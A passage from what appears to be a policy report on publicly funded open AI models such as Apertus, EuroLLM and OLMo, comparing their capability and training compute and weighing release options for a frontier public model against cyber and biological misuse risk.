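| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 67.7% | Apache 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 67.3% | Meta's own |
| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 69.8% | Alibaba's own |

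The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software. By these scores, Apertus was about as good as a commercial open model Meta had released 14 months earlier. EuroLLM has since added a 22-billion-parameter version, and the Allen Institute released Olmo 3 in November 2025. In the institute's own tests, Olmo 3's reasoning version scored 96% on MATH, a set of competition problems. That is a large improvement, but commercial developers had already moved on to harder tests.

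Compute doesn't explain why these models are weaker than the leading Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, slightly fewer than Apertus. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to GPT-5's 150. Moonshot presumably had better data and methods, and put more effort into refining the model after its initial training. The US National AI Research Resource could train a model of Apertus's size in about 36 days if all its 5,000 chips worked together, so a skilled public team could build a much more capable model without a larger computer.

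The comparison also illustrates how better training methods weaken compute thresholds. Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4 but falls below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 is above the threshold, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations by Epoch AI's estimate.

Apertus, EuroLLM and OLMo add very little risk today, because anyone looking for help with an attack can download GLM-5.3 instead. They also add little for a business that wants the most capable free model. Their main contribution is openness about training. Commercial developers typically publish weights but not the data behind them, while the Apertus team and the Allen Institute also publish their training code and their data, or the means to rebuild it. This lets researchers trace a model's answer back to the texts it learned from. They can also remove one kind of text and train the model again, as *Deep Ignorance* did with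 its own models.

Apertus's training data also covers more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. A Chinese or American model may still perform better in some of them, because stronger models often do well even in languages that make up little of their training data. The value of public models for small languages therefore depends on whether speakers get better answers from them, and speakers' own judgments are a better test of that than a general benchmark.

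### If a public body trained at the frontier

A public model would add much more risk if it were more capable than every other open model. One of the EU's planned gigafactories would have enough chips to train a frontier model in about five months. If the EU published the weights as soon as training ended, attackers would get an open model at that level four to seven months sooner than they otherwise would, and public ownership would not make the copies any safer.

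A public developer could choose among four ways of providing access, which differ mainly in whether it can change its mind later.

| Option | Who can use the model | Can the operator withdraw it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate open release | Everyone | No | Attackers get it as soon as defenders do |
| Staged release | Selected defenders, then everyone | Only until it publishes the weights | The delay may be too short |
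| Supervised access | Registered users, through the operator's service | Yes | The operator sees every request and may refuse honest users |
| Withheld weights, no outside access | The government's own staff | Yes | Outsiders can't check the model |

Z.ai used a staged release for GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. During that time it worked with selected security partners, which gave them a chance to find serious flaws. Many open-weight developers have done less, but two weeks is too short for most organisations to repair what the partners find.

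Anthropic gave defenders more time by keeping Mythos Preview closed. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders it gave access to found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. These defenders had almost five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. The drawback, which Z.ai complained about, is that Anthropic chose who could take part.

A public body would be well placed to combine the two approaches. It could first give small security teams and volunteer maintainers supervised access on published terms, and release the weights later. It would lose no sales by waiting, although politicians who funded the model may want to announce an open release before an election. It would also have to protect the weights from theft until their release.

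The release date should depend more on test results than on a fixed number of weeks. For cyber abilities, the public body could publish its model's weights once another open-weight model performs about as well on tests like AISI's, because the marginal risk would then be small. At the current lag, researchers and businesses might wait about half a year for the weights while using the supervised service. If no other developer released a comparable open-weight model, the weights would stay closed for longer.

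This condition would be too weak for biology. Defenders can repair a software flaw after a model exposes it, but nobody can quickly protect a population against a new disease. A government also shouldn't release a second dangerous model just because another developer carelessly released one, since the second might be easier to use or better at some steps. A public developer should therefore filter information about biological threats out of its training data from the start. If tests still show that the model gives substantial help, it should keep the weights closed, whatever other developers have released.
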